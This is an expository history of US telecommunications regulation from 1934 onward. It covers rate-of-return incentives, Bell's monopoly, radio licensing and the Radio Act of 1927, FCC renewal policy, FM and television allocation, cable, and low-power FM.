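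The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal regulation of telephones and radio to the new FCC. Mueller describes the act as little more than a consolidation of existing laws, but section 214 extended to telephone companies a rule that Congress had applied to railroads in 1920. No carrier could build, buy or operate a new interstate line until the FCC certified that "public convenience and necessity" required it. The section exempted lines within a single state and short local lines.

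The rule was meant to prevent wasteful duplication, which customers would eventually pay for through their bills. It placed the burden of proof on the company that wanted to build. It had little effect at first because less than 2% of telephone traffic crossed state lines, and the states controlled the rest. It became important decades later, when other companies wanted to sell long-distance service.

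### What rate-of-return regulation rewards

With competitors gone, commissions had to decide what a telephone company could charge. They used a formula:

Allowed revenue = operating cost + (allowed rate of return × capital)

Capital here means the money invested in buildings, wires and equipment, less depreciation. Operating costs include wages, taxes and each year's depreciation. Suppose a company has $200 million of capital and operating costs of $50 million, and the commission allows a return of 8%. The company may collect $66 million, which covers its operating costs plus a $16 million return. If investors would have supplied the money for 6%, or $12 million, shareholders receive $4 million extra.

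Now suppose the company can buy $100 million of equipment that would cut its operating costs by $5 million a year. At 6%, the money costs $6 million a year, so the purchase wastes $1 million a year, but the company still gains from it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $200 million | $300 million |
| Operating cost | $50 million | $45 million |
| Allowed return at 8% | $16 million | $24 million |
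| Customers pay | $66 million | $69 million |
| Return investors need, at 6% | $12 million | $18 million |
| Extra for shareholders | $4 million | $6 million |

Customers pay $3 million more, shareholders gain $2 million, and the remaining $1 million is lost. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). In their model the company behaves as if capital cost less than it really does. If r is the true cost of capital and s the allowed return, the company acts as if the cost were

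r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it collect one more dollar. With r at 6%, s at 8% and λ at one half, the company treats capital as costing 4%. It would therefore buy the equipment in the example, which saves 5% of its price each year. Demand sets a limit, because at some point higher bills drive customers away.

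The effect disappears if the allowed return equals the true cost of capital. It also weakens when years pass between rate reviews, because until the next review the company keeps any money it saves. Economists who tested the prediction on electric companies in the 1970s got conflicting results. Averch and Johnson also saw a danger to competitors: a regulated company could enter another market at a loss, add the investment to its capital, and recover the money from its telephone customers.

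Under the formula, it mattered that Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer AT&T owned. From 1881 Western Electric sold only to Bell, according to Telephone Collectors International, although it later sold to independents too. If Western Electric charged $110 million for equipment worth $100 million, it would keep the extra $10 million as profit. The operating company would also add that $10 million to its capital, earn 8% on it, and recover it through depreciation. Because AT&T owned both companies, the operating company lacked an ordinary buyer's incentive to look for a cheaper supplier.

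State commissions regulated the operating companies but usually had no direct power over Western Electric's prices. In *Smith v. Illinois Bell* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court told a lower court to examine Western Electric's costs and profits on its sales to Illinois Bell. AT&T maintained that Western Electric charged less than other manufacturers. But few other large buyers remained to test that claim, because Bell had absorbed many of the independents that bought elsewhere. Bell also barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied (a "foreign attachment") to its lines, which kept them from buying their own equipment.

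### Was a single system inevitable?

The usual justification is that the telephone was a natural monopoly, meaning that a second network would be wasteful. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) adds that the company running the single network in each area accepted duties to the public in return for its monopoly.

Mueller's main objection is that larger exchanges cost more per subscriber on the switchboards of the time. With N subscribers there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers can make 4,950 different connections and 1,000 can make 499,500. Regulators usually allowed rates to rise as exchanges grew. A second company did duplicate poles and wires, but the strongest argument for a single system was that customers could reach everyone with one subscription.

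The larger system's advantage could produce a local monopoly without help from the law. By 1916 customers in Buffalo were moving to Bell, the larger system there, even though the independent had installed modern automatic switches. In Jamestown customers were moving to the independent, which was larger. A town might therefore end up with one system, but not necessarily Bell's, and in Los Angeles Bell and the independent were still nearly equal after more than ten years.

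The natural-monopoly account explains why many people wanted a single network in each town, but it explains the ban on entry less well. If one company could serve New Washington more cheaply, the newcomer would probably have failed without the commission stepping in. Weiman and Levin add evidence that at least one Bell company worked to obtain the rules that protected it. These histories suggest that a unified service was popular because customers wanted to reach everyone, while the law and Bell's tactics did much to decide which company would own it.

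### Coverage and quality

The competitive years account for much of the telephone's coverage. AT&T counted 19,550 places with an exchange in 1917, and the number of exchanges grew by only about 3% in the next 15 years. In 1920 about 39% of farms had a telephone, compared with 30% of all households. The share of farms with one was 86% in Iowa, where independents had been strong, and 6% in South Carolina. Wealth explains part of that difference, and Mueller finds a weaker link with the independents' share of telephones than with wealth.

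Under the monopoly, the share of households with a telephone rose from 30% to about 92% in the 60 years before the break-up. Bell supporters attribute this to regulators' policy of using long-distance profits to keep local service cheap. Mueller replies that regulators did little of this before the late 1960s. Incomes also rose greatly over the period, so neither side can explain the whole increase.

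Bell's best claim was the quality of its long-distance service. On the independents' networks, a long call might pass through so many exchanges that the callers could no longer hear each other. After 1900 Bell planned its routes to avoid this, and in 1915 it opened a line across the continent. Its local record was uneven. In Middletown, New York, in 1901, where the independent had 400 subscribers and Bell had 89, a Bell inspector found six people waiting for long-distance calls in a dark space less than six feet square. Having two systems also improved reliability, since a business with a telephone on each could still make calls when one network failed.

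## How radio moved from open registration to scarce licences, 1912 to 1934

In 1912, Congress passed a law that entitled almost any American to a radio licence. Twenty years later, a newcomer in many states could get on the air only by taking over a frequency or hours that another station was using. There was a better reason to limit the number of radio stations than the number of telephone companies, because one station can interfere with another's broadcasts from hundreds of miles away.

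### Why stations interfere

A radio station's frequency is the number of times a second its wave repeats. A receiver picks out a station by responding only to its frequency. Engineers in the 1920s measured frequency in kilocycles, or thousands of cycles a second (now called kilohertz), though many people gave the wavelength in metres instead. Dividing 300,000 by either figure gives the other, so a wave of 360 metres has a frequency of about 833 kilocycles.

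A broadcast takes up some room on either side of its frequency, so channels need space between them, which American regulators set at 10 kilocycles. Two stations on the same channel cause worse interference. A listener may hear both programmes at once, and even where one is too faint to follow, the two waves usually differ slightly in frequency and the receiver turns the difference into a whistle. From 1927 the regulator let a station stray by up to half a kilocycle. Two stations on the same channel that strayed that far in opposite directions produced a steady note of 1,000 cycles a second, about two octaves above middle C. Engineers called this heterodyne interference, and it particularly bothered farmers, who relied on weak signals from distant cities.

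The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which gave 96 channels spaced 10 kilocycles apart. The United States left six of them to Canada. The Federal Radio Commission (1928), which Congress had created in 1927, counted 698 stations on the other 90 channels in July of that year, some of which took turns on the air.

### Licences for the asking, 1912 to 1926

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to send signals across state lines without a licence from the secretary of commerce. But the secretary had no power to refuse a licence to an American citizen or company, so the system was in substance registration. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc.* (1923), the D.C. Circuit quoted the House committee behind the bill, which had compared the licence to the papers the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships and described the system as "an enumeration" of stations.

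Congress wrote the 1912 Act with ships and telegraph companies in mind, and the system worked well enough for them. Then the number of broadcasting stations grew from 28 at the end of 1921 to 576 a year later (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Commerce Department at first put them all on 360 metres, so stations in the same town had to take turns. In January 1923 Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, called the situation "simply intolerable". In *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, he wrote that no adequate solution was possible until Congress released the waves between 600 and 1,600 metres. The 1912 Act reserved those waves for the government, so it was partly responsible for the crowding.

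The Intercity Radio Company sent wireless telegrams from New York. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused a new one because he could not find a wavelength that would avoid interference with other stations. The court ordered him to issue one, holding that he could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference but could not refuse the company a licence.

In the spring of 1923 Hoover used the authority the court had left him to spread the stations over about 70 channels, giving clearer channels and higher power to large broadcasters such as AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). When the channels filled up, he made stations share hours, and eventually he stopped issuing licences despite the ruling.

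People who could not get a licence could still buy a station, because the department recognised the buyer as the new licence holder. Licences, which the department issued free, therefore came to have a market price. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a local station for $50,000 in 1924. In January 1926 the department told the Chicago Federation of Labor, which had applied for a licence, that no frequencies were left. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying a station would cost the federation $250,000. Later that year AT&T sold its New York station, WEAF, to RCA for $1 million, of which $200,000 was for the equipment and $800,000 for the channel, making the licence rent unusually easy to measure.

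Hoover's system ended with a dispute over one station's hours and wavelength. The Zenith Radio Corporation, near Chicago, was licensed to broadcast only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times on a wavelength the government had not assigned to it, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the District Court for the Northern District of Illinois could find no rule from Congress for how the secretary of commerce should divide time between Zenith and General Electric, and he refused to stretch an ambiguous criminal law to cover the case.

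This went further than the Intercity ruling, which had at least let the secretary choose wavelengths. Hoover asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, which view was right. On 8 July 1926 Donovan answered that the secretary could not assign channels, fix hours or limit power.

### The breakdown and the Oak Leaves case

For the next seven and a half months, stations chose their own frequencies, hours, power and locations. A December 1926 magazine article quoted by Hazlett reported that about 75 stations had opened since July and a similar number had changed wavelength. Listeners heard squeals and jumbled voices. Nearly all the broadcasters urged Hoover to arrange a voluntary agreement. He had held an industry conference every year since 1922, but this time he declined.

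One local court protected the station that had used a frequency first, although no federal official now did. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, had broadcast on 302.8 metres (about 990 kilocycles) since December 1925 to an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's case summary, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved to a frequency within 40 kilocycles of WGN's. WGN sued, arguing that stations within 100 miles of each other needed 50 kilocycles between them. The defendant replied that 40 was enough, blamed listeners' poor receivers, and argued that nobody could own a wavelength.

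Judge Francis Wilson sided with WGN. He reasoned that a station's wavelength was like a trade name, which the law already protected when a business had spent money making it known to the public. He held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newcomer to stay 50 kilocycles away until a final hearing. The Federal Radio Commission later chose the same spacing for stations in the same city.

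The decision was a temporary order from one county court, but it offered a way to deal with interference without a regulator. It would also have protected incumbents such as WGN. A newcomer could have used an empty frequency or bought out an existing station, but the Chicago Federation of Labor would still have faced a price of $250,000.

### The Radio Act of 1927

In December 1926 Congress required every licence holder to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927, repealed the 1912 law and set up the Federal Radio Commission, with one member from each of five regional zones. The commission could grant a licence only if it would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase close to the one that state commissions were using to keep out telephone companies. A broadcasting licence could last at most three years,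 according to the Federal Judicial Center. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences and gave the commission no power to censor programmes.

In April 1927, in one of its first decisions, the commission declined to widen the broadcast band. It maintained that other services had already crowded the frequencies on either side. Broadcasters had argued that listeners would need new receivers if the band were widened. Hazlett replies that listeners could have kept their old sets and heard the original band with fewer stations on it.

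The Federal Radio Commission was also cautious about the length of licences. The first ones ran for 60 days, and ten successive general orders extended them for a few weeks or months at a time. These extensions cost the stations little, but they made it hard for any station to plan or borrow.

### General Orders 32 and 40

In March 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which told the commission to give each zone an equal share of licences, channels, hours and power. Southern congressmen had complained of unfair treatment. The Northeastern zone had slightly fewer people than the Southern one, but its stations had nearly four times the total power. The commission could meet the quotas only by closing or moving stations, especially in the crowded Midwest.

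In General Order 32, the commission listed 164 stations, 91 of them in the Midwestern zone, whose records made it doubt that they deserved renewal. Each had to show that keeping it on the air would serve the public interest, a requirement that more than 500 other stations did not face. The hearings took place in Washington over two weeks in July 1928.

Of the 164 stations, 81 escaped any penalty, 12 had to cut their power substantially, four went on probation and five survived by merging. The remaining 62 lost their licences. The commission ruled against 26, another 32 did not defend themselves, and four surrendered their licences. The commission did not record why the 32 stayed away. Some may have had no case, and others may have been unable to afford the trip.

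General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, sorted the 90 channels into classes.

| Channels | Power limit | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25,000 watts, or 50,000 on trial | "Cleared" channels for reaching distant listeners, eight per zone |
| 35 | 1,000 watts | Usually two or three stations per channel |
| 4 | 5,000 watts | Stations in two or more zones |
| 5 | 1,000 watts | Stations in all five zones |
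| 6 | About 100 watts | Local stations in all five zones |

The commission expected excellent reception on 80% of the channels. Radio Broadcast, a magazine for radio enthusiasts, agreed that the plan vastly increased the number of stations reasonably free of whistling interference. One commissioner, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan, partly because he thought 10,000 watts was enough for any station.

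The commission said it chose stations for the best channels by their history, their popularity, the quality of their equipment and their obedience to the rules. These criteria were reasonable, but a station that already had money and a good channel would do better on nearly all of them. The commission also considered it wasteful for a city station to play ordinary phonograph records, which were the cheapest programmes a small station could offer. In 1929 it added that if two stations were otherwise equal, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better claim.

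The commission denied that it favoured the networks, which supplied the same programmes to many stations, though it acknowledged that many stations joined one after getting a good assignment. In September 1928 it tried to limit the networks with General Order 43, which would have barred two cleared-channel stations less than 300 miles apart from carrying the same programme for more than an hour each evening. Listeners protested, and the commission postponed the order five times and repealed it in December 1929 before it had taken effect, as the Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) and later issues record.

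Large companies did not always get what they wanted. General Electric went to court after the commission refused to renew the licence of its station in Schenectady, New York, on the old terms (*General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1929).

### Educational, labour and religious stations

The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13% of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7%. The commission had let nearly all of them broadcast for only part of the day, which made it hard to build an audience, and many closed for lack of money. But dozens seem to have left the air before the commission existed, since the Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924.

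The evidence on labour and religious stations comes from individual cases rather than counts. The Chicago Federation of Labor had failed to get a licence under Hoover. The Unity School of Christianity's station in Kansas City, Missouri, WOQ, shared a channel with KFH in Wichita. According to the broadcasters' trade association, NAB (1933), the commission gave KFH full-time use of the channel in 1933 and closed WOQ, overruling its examiner, who had recommended renewing WOQ's licence.

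The zone quotas encouraged such contests. The Federal Radio Commission's (1932) published rules directed applicants in a state that had reached its quota to ask for a facility already in use there, so a newcomer normally had to displace an existing station. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission did not have to preserve an existing allocation if a fair distribution required a change. An incumbent could therefore lose its place, but a weak station with a few hours a week was easier to displace than a popular one with a full schedule.

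### Scarcity and the fear of a radio monopoly

The traditional explanation for the 1927 Act is that the airwaves had room for only so many stations, so somebody had to choose among them. Justice Felix Frankfurter gave this account for the Supreme Court in 1943. The main evidence for it is the breakdown of 1926 and the improvement in reception after 1928. Those events show that stations needed exclusive channels, but not that a government body had to judge which applicants deserved them.

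Moss and Fein (2003) argue in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that lawmakers cared less about interference than about a few companies gaining control of a powerful political instrument. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, rivals could start new ones, but nobody could start a new radio station once the channels were full. Senator James Couzens of Michigan questioned the Commerce Department's solicitor about the sale of stations in Chicago and worried that one buyer could acquire them all.

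Moss and Fein also point to the Act's bans on monopoly and foreign control. They compare a market that gave channels to the highest bidders to a market in votes, which would be efficient in a narrow sense but still intolerable.

### Coase's mistake theory

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress had made an error. Almost everything is scarce, he pointed out, including land, and growing wheat on a field interferes with parking cars on it. The usual remedy is to give someone an exclusive right to the field and let people trade such rights. Congress could have done the same with frequencies, and Coase proposed selling them. One piece of evidence in his favour is that Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, said as late as 1958 that he had never considered an auction.

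Hazlett showed that the people who wrote the 1927 Act understood property rights in frequencies well. The Commerce Department's solicitor had told senators in 1926 that stations were sold with their wavelengths, and that two Washington stations sharing a channel had divided the hours between themselves. One of them later bought the other's time. Congressman Wallace White, who wrote a competing radio bill, said after the Act passed that some members had foreseen courts giving ownership to whoever used a wavelength first. Congress made stations sign away that claim, so it had considered private ownership, though it may never have seriously considered auctions.

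### Hazlett's bargain

Hazlett himself explains the Act as a deal in which large broadcasters got free channels and protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over who could broadcast. An auction would have sent the money to the Treasury, where neither group could have controlled it. Educational and other non-profit groups also supported licensing, because they hoped to do better at a hearing than in a market, but most did worse than they had hoped.

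At Hoover's 1925 conference, before the airwaves fell into chaos, the National Association of Broadcasters called for a licensing test based on public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations. The conference also voted against extending the band to 2,000 kilocycles, which would have made room for about 50 more channels. Hazlett argues that Hoover then let the chaos continue in order to force Congress to act. Senator Clarence Dill, the main author of the Radio Act of 1927, wrote that "chaos in the air will be righted as a matter of business", and considered control over the use of the airwaves more pressing.

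Charlotte Twight pointed out that Congress was already moving towards a law months before the Oak Leaves decision, which Hazlett treats as the trigger. Hugh Aitken was more sympathetic to Hazlett's account but still thought it placed a lot of weight on one state court decision, even one widely discussed in the industry. Moss and Fein accept that broadcasters benefited, but do not think this proves that they and Congress had made a deal beforehand. The limit on foreign ownership is hard to fit into such a deal, because it reduced the number of possible buyers for a station.

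Some of Hazlett's own evidence also shows that broadcasters did not get everything they wanted from Congress. Many wanted permanent ownership, and Congress refused it. RCA and the broadcasters' association preferred White's bill, which would have left licensing with Hoover's department, but Congress chose a version closer to Dill's. The big stations had less success with the wording of the Act than with the commission, which gave them much of what they wanted after 1927.

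### The re-enactment of 1934

When Congress merged telephone and radio regulation in 1934, it had a chance to reconsider the 1927 law and could see how the commission had interpreted the public interest. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, points out that Congress re-enacted the law in full. He argues that if the law had been a mistake, or if Congress had wanted a wider range of voices, Congress should have changed it.

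Congress had other proposals before it. NAB (1934) attacked a bill that would have cut the maximum licence term from three years to one and required the new regulator to study reserving channels for special interests. The broadcasters evidently thought these changes could hurt them.

The re-enactment in 1934 is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress mainly wanted diverse stations, because the number of educational stations had fallen by more than half by then. Moss and Fein partly explain this by suggesting that legislators afraid of a radio tyrant may have been content with bland commercial networks that sought the largest possible audience. The re-enactment is weaker evidence against Coase, since people who misunderstood the problem in 1927 could still have misunderstood it in 1934. The 1934 vote is also a poor guide to who wanted the law in 1927, because the stations that did well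 in 1928 had almost six years to build up audiences and advertising income, and could spend some of that money defending the law.

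## What broadcast licences protected, and what auctions changed, from 1934

The Communications Act of 1934 carried over the three-year limit on broadcasting licences and the rule that no station owned its frequency, but in practice most stations kept their channels for as long as they wanted them. The FCC spent the next six decades deciding who could have the remaining channels, how many there would be, and how far new technologies could compete with existing stations.

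### How the FCC chose among applicants

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1,230 kilocycles. In May the Ashbacker Radio Corporation asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The two stations would have interfered intolerably with each other. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing, and on the same day it offered Ashbacker a hearing on its application.

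In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that offering Ashbacker a hearing after granting a competing application gave it very little, because it would now have to dislodge a licence holder. The FCC therefore had to hear competing applications together. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He assumed that the FCC had weighed both applications before choosing, and thought the majority was imposing court procedures on an agency that Congress had left free to set its own.

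After *Ashbacker* the FCC held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued over who would serve the public better. The 1934 Act listed no criteria, so the commission developed them case by case and in 1965 published a list, which the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971) describes. The FCC favoured owners who would work full-time at the station and had no newspapers or other stations. It also considered each applicant's character, past broadcasting record, proposed programmes and efficient use of the frequency.

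Nobody could measure most of these criteria, and the FCC never fixed their weights. Applicants could promise local programmes they might not make, or arrange their ownership on paper to score well. The hearings also attracted lobbying. Richard Mack, an FCC commissioner, resigned in 1958 after a congressional inquiry found that he had accepted loans and other payments from a lawyer who was helping the winning applicant for a Miami television channel. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owners who worked at their stations, because the FCC had no evidence that they ran them better.

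The hearings were also slow. When the FCC used them to license the first 30 cellular telephone markets in the early 1980s, applicants waited an average of 752 days for a construction permit, according to *The Comparative Renewal Process* (Tollin and Kirk, 1993).

### Why challengers almost never displaced a sitting holder

When a licence expired, anyone could apply for it. The burden on a challenger changed several times.

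| Year | Decision or rule | What a challenger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | *Hearst* | Advantages that outweighed even an ordinary record |
| 1963 | *Wabash Valley* | Proof of superior service, plus an advantage on other criteria |
| 1969 | *WHDH* | An advantage on ownership, if the incumbent's programmes were only average |
| 1970 | FCC policy statement | Proof that the incumbent's service had not been "substantial" |
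| 1971 | *Citizens* | The better case overall, after a full hearing |
| 1996 | Telecommunications Act | A prior decision by the FCC to refuse renewal |

The reasoning in *Hearst* was that a station's past performance is the best guide to its future performance, while a newcomer has only a plan. That is sensible in any single case, but a newcomer to broadcasting can never have a record, so the incumbent would win unless its own record was very bad.

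In 1969 the FCC took Channel 5 in Boston from WHDH, whose owner also published a newspaper, and gave it to a challenger. It was the first time an incumbent had lost a renewal on a comparison of the applicants. The FCC judged WHDH's programmes average, gave it no credit for them, and marked it down for its other media holdings and because its owners took little part in running the station. The case was unusual because WHDH had been operating on a four-month temporary licence, the result of earlier improper conduct in its dealings with the commission. The appeals court relied on that history when it upheld the decision.

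Broadcasters reacted as though every licence was now at risk. One trade magazine ran an article headed "$3 Billion in Stations Down the Drain". Senator John Pastore introduced a bill that would let rivals apply for a licence only after the FCC had refused to renew it, and more than 100 congressmen and 23 senators soon supported the bill. Citizens' groups told the Senate that the bill would keep minorities out of station ownership. Minorities then held no more than a dozen of about 7,500 broadcast licences.

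The bill stalled, and in January 1970 the FCC adopted much the same rule in a policy statement, without a formal rule-making. An incumbent that had given "substantial" service would win renewal without any examination of its rivals' merits. For more than a year afterwards, nobody challenged a television renewal. Preparing an application could cost up to $250,000 in a large market. At that cost, a challenger for a station worth $10 million would need at least a one-in-40 chance of winning to break even, and under the policy its chance was lower.

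In 1971 the D.C. Circuit held the statement unlawful because it denied challengers the full hearing that *Ashbacker* required, but agreed that a superior record should count heavily in the incumbent's favour. That concession mattered more than the ruling, as the FCC went on granting incumbents a renewal expectancy while the court kept objecting to how it did so. In the case of Cowles, a Florida television company, the FCC renewed the licence despite acknowledging four points against renewal. The court sent this decision back because the FCC had not properly investigated the four points or explained how it weighed them against the company's record, as the court recounted in *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. F. C. C.* (1982). The FCC then gave fuller reasons for the same result, and the court accepted them.

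Tollin and Kirk wrote in 1993 that challengers "virtually never win" once the FCC grants a renewal expectancy. Incumbents did sometimes lose their licences through disqualification. In 1981, more than a decade after rivals had applied for RKO General's Boston television licence, the courts upheld a finding that the company had not been candid with the FCC, and it then lost the licence.

Renewal expectancy had a real justification, because few people would invest in a studio and a news department if a well-drafted proposal could take the channel away three years later. Challenges were also expensive for everyone. One licensee complained that its staff had to review 14,000 pages of records to answer one of 299 written questions. Some challengers applied mainly in the hope that the incumbent would pay them to withdraw. Tollin and Kirk, who practised at a telecommunications law firm, proposed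 that the FCC judge the incumbent alone first and consider challengers only if the incumbent failed.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made that procedure law for broadcasters. The FCC must renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse, and it may not consider whether someone else would do better. The Act also raised the maximum licence term to eight years. This gave broadcasters what the Pastore bill had offered them in 1969. The Act ended the waste of comparative renewals, but newcomers could then enter only by buying a station or finding an unused channel.

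### FM, television and cable

The supply of unused channels depended on the FCC's plans for the spectrum. The engineer Edwin Armstrong developed FM radio in the 1930s. It had much less static than AM and needed its own band, so it could have opened radio to many new owners. From 1941 the FCC gave FM the frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz (a megahertz is 1,000 kilocycles a second). By 1945 there were about 50 FM stations and roughly 400,000 receivers.

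In June 1945 the FCC moved FM to a higher band, which became 88 to 108 megahertz. Existing receivers could not pick up the new frequencies, and stations needed new transmitters. The FCC justified the move by forecasting that, in years of high sunspot activity, the upper atmosphere would reflect distant signals and cause interference on the old band. Armstrong disputed the forecast, and critics pointed out that the FCC then assigned part of the old band to television, which was even more sensitive to interference. The FCC may have believed its forecast, but the delay to FM benefited AM station owners and the companies about to sell television sets. FM did not overtake AM in listeners until the late 1970s.

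The freeze on new television applications was even longer. In September 1948 the FCC stopped accepting them while it worked out how to prevent interference between the stations it had already approved. It expected to finish in about six months, but the freeze lasted until 1952. The 108 stations that already had permits could go ahead, and many had a city to themselves. As the number of homes with television rose from about one million to more than 15 million, these stations built up audiences that no newcomer could compete for.

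The plan that ended the freeze provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities, aiming to give as many towns as possible a station of their own. Only 617 of the stations were on the existing VHF channels, 2 to 13. The other 1,436 were on new UHF channels, which most existing sets could not receive and whose signals carried less well. Dozens of UHF stations soon failed. Congress eventually required new sets to receive UHF, but the rule took effect only in 1964.

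Giving small towns their own stations used up VHF channels that large cities could have had, because stations on the same channel must be far apart. Only a few cities got four or more commercial VHF stations. This badly hurt DuMont, the smallest of the four national networks, because a network needs a station in each large market, and stations in cities with only two or three usually joined NBC, CBS or ABC. DuMont had proposed a plan with at least four VHF channels in most large cities, but the FCC rejected it. DuMont closed in 1956, and no lasting fourth network appeared until Fox started in 1986.

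The allocation plan was not the only cause of DuMont's failure. DuMont was short of money and had no radio network to supply stars and profits. The FCC also counted stations owned by Paramount, a large shareholder, toward DuMont's ownership limit. DuMont had even gained from the freeze in Pittsburgh, where it owned the only station. But the plan made it hard for any fourth network to succeed, however well run. In an interview, *Does Our Spectrum System Need to Be Revamped?* (Tews 2026), Thomas Hazlett noted that the FCC had set aside 81 television channels but viewers in Los Angeles could receive only seven or eight. Most of the rest sat empty to prevent interference.

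The FCC also considered whether a newcomer would hurt an existing station's income. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1940 that the 1934 Act protects the public and does not shield a licensee from competition. A federal appeals court qualified this in 1958, after Carroll Broadcasting objected to a proposed station in Bremen, Georgia, 12 miles from its own town, saying the area could not support two stations. The court held that the FCC had to hear evidence on whether competition would leave listeners with worse service overall. Very few applicants, if any, lost their case on this ground before the FCC abandoned the Carroll doctrine in 1988. The doctrine's main effect was to let an incumbent delay a rival and raise the rival's legal costs.

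Cable television began as a way to bring stations to towns with poor reception. It became a threat to local broadcasters when cable companies started importing stations from distant cities. In 1962 the FCC refused a Wyoming company the microwave links it needed to import stations, because the only local station might fail. In 1966 the FCC began regulating all cable systems. In the 100 largest markets, a company had to show at a hearing that importing distant stations would serve the public interest, which largely stopped cable from growing in the big cities.

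The stated aim was to protect free local television, especially the weak UHF stations that the FCC's own plan had created. The commission did not study the effect on local stations until the late 1970s, when it found that imported stations took little of their audience. It repealed the limits in 1980. Courts had already struck down most of its restrictions on films and sport on pay channels. About a fifth of homes had cable in 1980, and more than half did by the end of the decade. Much of that growth came from satellites, which made national cable channels cheap to distribute, but cable companies could not have made full use of them under the old rules.

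### What the delays cost

The most careful estimates of the cost of delay are for cellular telephones. The FCC decided in 1970 to give them frequencies, mostly from the highest UHF television channels, but commercial service began only in 1983. In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelly estimated that this delay had cost the United States about $86 billion. The MIT economist Jerry Hausman later found that by the mid-1990s consumers were gaining tens of billions of dollars a year from the service, so even a few years' delay was expensive.

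The $86 billion figure rests on the assumption that companies could have started service in 1973, when the portable telephone was still a laboratory prototype. Tokyo had a cellular network in 1979, which suggests that better regulation could have avoided at least four years of delay. Television station owners were only one cause of the delay, because the FCC also spent years deciding whether AT&T should have the whole market. There is no comparable figure for FM radio or a fourth television network, partly because listeners and viewers paid nothing, so economists have no prices to use in estimating how much they would have valued more choice.

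### Low-power FM and the interference claim

In January 2000 the FCC created a licence for non-commercial FM stations of up to 100 watts, which could reach listeners about three and a half miles away. Churches, schools and community groups wanted the licences. A full-power station can use up to 100,000 watts and can cost millions of dollars to buy.

To find room in cities, the FCC dropped a rule that would have set a minimum distance between the new stations and any existing station three channels (0.6 megahertz) away on the dial. The National Association of Broadcasters and National Public Radio objected that the small stations would drown out existing ones. The association gave members of Congress a compact disc that it said demonstrated the interference, but the FCC's engineers said the disc was misleading.

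A rough calculation shows how large the problem could be. In open space, the strength of a station's signal is about

E = 7√P / d

where E is in volts per metre, P is the station's power in watts and d is the distance in metres. Under the FCC's standards for full-power stations, a signal three channels away causes harmful interference only if it is about 100 times as strong as the one the listener wants. At the edge of a typical full-power station's protected area, the wanted signal is 0.001 volts per metre, so the other signal would have to reach 0.1. A 100-watt station produces that at 700 metres. Closer to the full-power station, where its signal is ten times stronger, the distance shrinks to 70 metres. The area at risk is therefore a small circle around the new transmitter.

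In December 2000 Congress sided with the broadcasters and restored the spacing rule, which removed most of the openings in large cities. It also ordered independent tests. The FCC hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering organisation, which set up temporary low-power transmitters at several sites and checked how well different receivers picked up existing stations nearby. MITRE reported in 2003 that harmful interference reached a few tens of metres from the transmitter in the best case and slightly more than a kilometre in the worst. It recommended that Congress drop the spacing rule as long as each new station kept a modest distance from other stations' listeners.

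The FCC sent the recommendation to Congress in 2004, which did not act on it until December 2010, when it passed the Local Community Radio Act. The Act removed the rule for stations three channels apart. It kept the rule for stations two channels apart but allowed exceptions, and it made low-power stations responsible for fixing any interference they caused. When the FCC next accepted applications, in 2013, it received about 2,800.

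The broadcasters' concern had some basis, since a household next to a new transmitter could lose a distant station. But the claim used to justify keeping newcomers out was much broader, and engineers could test it for a small fraction of what the delay cost the applicants. The restriction still lasted more than seven years after the results came in, because the law required a test but did not say what should happen if the stations passed.

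### From hearings to lotteries

Economists, including Coase, had proposed selling licences since the 1950s. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists failed proposals to charge for spectrum, starting in 1927 and including a 1958 bill to auction television licences and a request by President Carter. In the 1970s the FCC imposed fees on its own authority, but the courts made it refund the money.

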